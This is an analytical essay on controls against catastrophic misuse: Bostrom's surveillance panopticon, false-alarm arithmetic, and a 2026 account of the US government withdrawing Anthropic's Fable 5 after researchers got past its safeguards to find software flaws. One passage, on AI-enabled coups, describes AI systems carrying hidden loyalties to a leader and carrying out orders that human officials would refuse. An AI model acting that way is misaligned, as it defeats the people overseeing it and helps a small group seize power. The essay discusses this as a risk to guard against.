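Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy, bans on materials and deterrence all fail in his scenario of an easily made nuclear bomb, and he doubts that persuasion could shrink the apocalyptic residual to zero. The remaining option is to catch people while they prepare, which he calls preventive policing. He argues that only an extremely effective version would protect against Type-1 vulnerabilities in general, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

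Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, or about $1.15 trillion a year for today's population. He thinks the savings on crime, courts and prisons could exceed the cost.

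Bostrom also argues against waiting until a dangerous technology appears. The surveillance system would take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to react if a blogger worked out how to misuse a new laboratory result. They could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom accepts that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it fully. For a pathogen that could kill billions, every country would need such a system, because an attacker would need only one unmonitored country. He therefore also wants a world authority, or a dominant superpower, that could compel reluctant states.

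Bostrom mentions that a despot could use the system to prevent rebellion, that people might become cautious and conventional, and that a bad world government might never lose power. He gives one large reason to build the system but doesn't say whether anyone should. Weighing that reason against the drawbacks is outside the scope of his paper, so an assessor has to do it.

The system works only if preparations take time and look different from innocent activity. Someone putting together glass, metal and a battery could be repairing a lamp.

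### A thousand false alarms for every plotter

Suppose a government monitors a billion people, of whom 1,000 are plotting mass murder. Its detector catches every plotter and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That is about a million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

If the detector flags a share f of innocent people and catches a share d of plotters, and plotters are a share p of the population, the number of false alarms per plotter caught is about

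f / (d × p)

The result is so large because p is only one in a million. The table shows how it changes with the detector's settings.

| Detector | Innocent people flagged | Plotters missed | False alarms per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 0.1% of innocent people, catches every plotter | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flags 0.01%, catches 90% | 100,000 | 100 | 111 |
| Flags 1%, catches 99.9% | 10,000,000 | 1 | 10,010 |

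A detector that flags fewer innocent people will usually miss more plotters. A government might accept missing 100 plotters if each could destroy one building, but it could hardly accept missing any if one could end civilisation. So the more destructive the weapon, the more innocent people the detector has to flag.

Checking the alarms would be affordable. If the detector judged each person once a year, about 100 full-time officers could spend ten minutes on each of the million cases. A system that monitored people continuously would make many more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people every day, checking the alarms would take about 21,000 officers each day, and the average innocent person would be flagged about once every three years.

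How much this matters depends on what happens to the people flagged. Being questioned by an officer is a nuisance, but Bostrom also mentions the possibility of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been ruined, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The first detector in the table fails even that standard, because it flags ten times as many innocent people per plotter.

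### When control adds to the danger

Oppression might also create new attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance and policing become oppressive, turn more people against humanity, and so seem to justify more surveillance.

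A novel is poor evidence for this, but Krueger and Malečková, the economists who studied Hezbollah's dead fighters, also found that countries with fewer civil liberties tended to produce more international terrorists. That is only a correlation, and most of those terrorists had political aims that required people to be alive.

Oppression would have to create many more plotters to cancel out a good surveillance system. If the police catch 90 per cent of plotters, the number of plotters would have to grow tenfold before as many got through as before. If they catch half, it would only have to double. Ćirković's objection is therefore strongest against governments that are oppressive and not very good at catching people. He accepts that if the world is unlucky enough, something like the panopticon may be necessary.

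He would first try to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones. The map would need guarding, since it would show attackers where to look.

The people who enforce controls on lethal tools may themselves be dangerous. Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, but many have wanted to seize power. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups* (2011) lists 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded.

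In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make coups easier by removing the need for human cooperation. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that did the same work might not refuse. A lone attacker becomes more dangerous for the same reason, because he can also now act without accomplices. *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three main risks: AI systems loyal to a leader personally, loyalties secretly built into a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

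Restricting a model to a few approved users reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also makes access more exclusive. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several bodies that can check one another, and auditing for hidden loyalties. The same idea can be applied to the panopticon. Bostrom suggests designing it so that several independent parties must agree before it operates, though he leaves open whether anyone could achieve this in practice.

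### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Few governments are considering freedom tags, so the harder judgements concern milder controls. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give three signs that an intervention is "extraordinary":

- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, rather than harm that has happened.
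- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools others misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these three features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work.

Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of American governments overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It eventually dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption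 became the basis of online shopping and banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect attempts to keep AI capabilities scarce to escalate in the same way. Rivals can match the best models within months, so a government serious about scarcity would have to restrict open-weight models and then license new releases. Toner's argument that controls become more invasive as a capability gets cheaper leads to the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan also object that the policy depends on a single chokepoint, so one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it. They would rather put the effort into resilience, which spreads defences across society.

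They admit that this requires Congress and many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. Presidents turn to extraordinary measures partly because they can impose them alone.

Their first criterion is hard to meet in the cases that worry Bostrom, because a government can't wait for proof of harm if the first successful attack could kill millions. It can still ask for evidence about the capability, such as a test showing that a tool gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. The other two criteria are easier to meet, since even an urgent danger rarely prevents a government from publishing its rules or allowing an appeal.

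### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

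Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court and has no end date. It also includes public defences, such as help for rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, and a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate fixes for software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing when the order was still a rumour, placed voluntary testing of this kind low on their scale.

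Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreign national from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could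 write the same code.

If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help, and withdrawing Fable did little to stop them. But outsiders know most of this from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its product back. Officials may also have feared that someone would extend the technique to more dangerous tasks.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and public access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, staff to help test them, and advance copies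 of its reports on misuse.

The withdrawal had all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Officials acted before any known harm, restricted a company and its customers because of what others might do, and used export rules that Congress had not written for this purpose.

### Voluntary testing or a licence?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the order and the withdrawal together created a licensing system in all but name. By his account, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. The government approved a wider release in early July. Conner argues that a company can't freely decline a request when it has just seen a rival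 lose its newest products.

The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) called it secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still couldn't establish which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

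Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's. He works for a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, but critics on the right have similar worries. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian institute, who said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic".

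The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) recounts that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. This doesn't prove that the export controls were political, but an outsider can't rule that out without seeing the evidence behind them.

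The legal basis is also doubtful. An article in Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an administration that acted without it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a strained fit for the action against Anthropic. The courts did not settle the matter, because the company complied and the government lifted the controls.

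Some critics want the government to have more formal power. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the June order outlines a workable system and regrets that taking part is voluntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects mainly that the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

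Conner likewise accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) adds that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

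So people agree more than the argument over the word "licensing" suggests. Many of the critics would let the government stop a dangerous release, but they want the government to follow published rules and answer to someone else.

### A ban at home and cooperation abroad

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

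Congress would have to debate and pass such a ban openly, so it would not bypass normal government. A ban on everyone also leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval. But it would be highly precautionary, and somebody would still have to decide which systems had the forbidden traits. If a single department made those decisions, its officials would have great power over the whole industry. An American ban also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

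In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese experts who meet in unofficial talks consider what their governments could do together. Kyle Chan proposes three steps. The two countries could agree on common limits on what models will do in cyber, chemical and biological work, so that an attacker can't switch to the more permissive country's models. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI. They could also set up a hotline, in case a terrorist group attacks one country and makes the other look responsible.

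Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese participants, wants cooperation to begin with small, specific projects and to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because those limits could hold back poorer countries. Michael O'Hanlon doubts such steps will be enough while the two powers remain rivals. He also points out that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than nuclear plants.

None of this requires the kind of world authority Bostrom describes, because each government would keep control of its own companies. Sharing names is the riskiest part, because either government could list a dissident as a dangerous actor, and a person on a secret foreign list would have nobody to appeal to. Information about methods of misuse would be safer to share and might be nearly as useful. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting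 incidents, so the hotline at least seems achievable.

### Five questions for any measure

An assessor can compare measures by asking five questions and scoring each answer from 0 to 2, where a higher score means more concentrated power or a more fragile system.

- **Who decides?** 0 if many people decide for themselves, 1 if several companies or agencies do, 2 if one authority does.
- **Who can appeal?** 0 if people can appeal to an independent body or have nothing to appeal against, 1 if they can only try another supplier, 2 if they can do neither.
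- **Whom does it monitor?** 0 for nobody in particular, 1 for people or companies that deal in one product, 2 for everyone.
- **Would one failure defeat it?** 0 if the damage stays local, 1 if it spreads widely, 2 if the whole measure can fail.
- **Does it expire?** 0 if it ends by itself or can simply stop, 1 if it has no end date but is easy to reverse, 2 if it is hard to undo.

The scores below are judgements about how each measure works in late 2026, except for mass surveillance, which follows Bostrom's description.

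| Measure | Who decides | Appeal | Monitoring | One failure | Expiry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public defences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiered model access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| DNA screening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Model licensing by executive action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Mass surveillance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

**Public defences** score 1. Building owners install their own air filters and website operators their own patches, usually without watching anyone or refusing anyone anything. The point is for failure, because many organisations may rely on the same product. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A compulsory defence, such as a vaccine mandate, would score higher.

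**Tiered model access** scores 5. Each AI company chooses its own approved users, and an organisation that one company refuses can apply to another. Companies monitor their users, but people can avoid this by not using the product. One stolen copy of a restricted model could defeat the arrangement. The restriction on any particular capability stops being effective within about a year, when open-weight models catch up, though companies will presumably restrict the next capability.

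**DNA screening** scores 6. The American government sets the standard, but suppliers decide whom to serve, and an honest buyer refused by one can try another. Suppliers check only people who order DNA. The measure gets 2 for failure because an attacker needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. The current policy replaced a 2024 framework, which shows that a new administration can change the rules fairly easily.

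**Model licensing** scores 8 in the form that critics see in the events of June. One government decides for every American developer. The 2018 law on export controls exempts such decisions from most ordinary court review, and the June order creates no enforceable rights. Licensing scores only 1 for monitoring because officials mainly monitor developers. A single bad decision can cut hundreds of millions of people off from a model, while attackers may get the same capability from a foreign open-weight model. Licensing also scores only 1 for expiry because a later president could revoke the order.

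**Mass surveillance** gets the maximum score. One authority would watch everyone, and whoever captured that authority would control the whole system. People might be able to explain themselves to an officer, but Bostrom doesn't describe an independent appeal. The cameras and the habits of obedience would be hard to remove. If several independent parties had to approve each use, the score for who decides would fall to 1 and the total to 9.

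A difference of one point means little, and adding the scores gives all five questions equal weight. Someone who lives under a government that persecutes its opponents might count the right of appeal twice.

The scores also depend heavily on how each measure is designed. If Congress passed a licensing law with court review and powers that lapsed after a fixed period, licensing's score would fall from 8 to 5, even though one agency still made the decisions. A law that required every DNA seller to screen could reduce screening's score for failure.

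An assessor should first ask which measures would reduce the risk enough, and then choose the one that concentrates the least power. A low score alone doesn't show that a measure works. Public defences score best, for example, but would be almost useless against nuclear bombs that were easy to make. For biology, DNA screening, cleaner air and faster vaccines might together make wider surveillance unnecessary. Bostrom suggests starting with targeted steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, but warns that they cover only some of the possible dangers.

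Anyone who proposes a measure with a high score should say in advance what its limits would be. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of AI restrictions whether they would also ban open-weight models, require approval for every release or stop researchers from moving abroad. A government could write its answers into the law, so that officials who later wanted to exceed those limits would have to ask Congress again.
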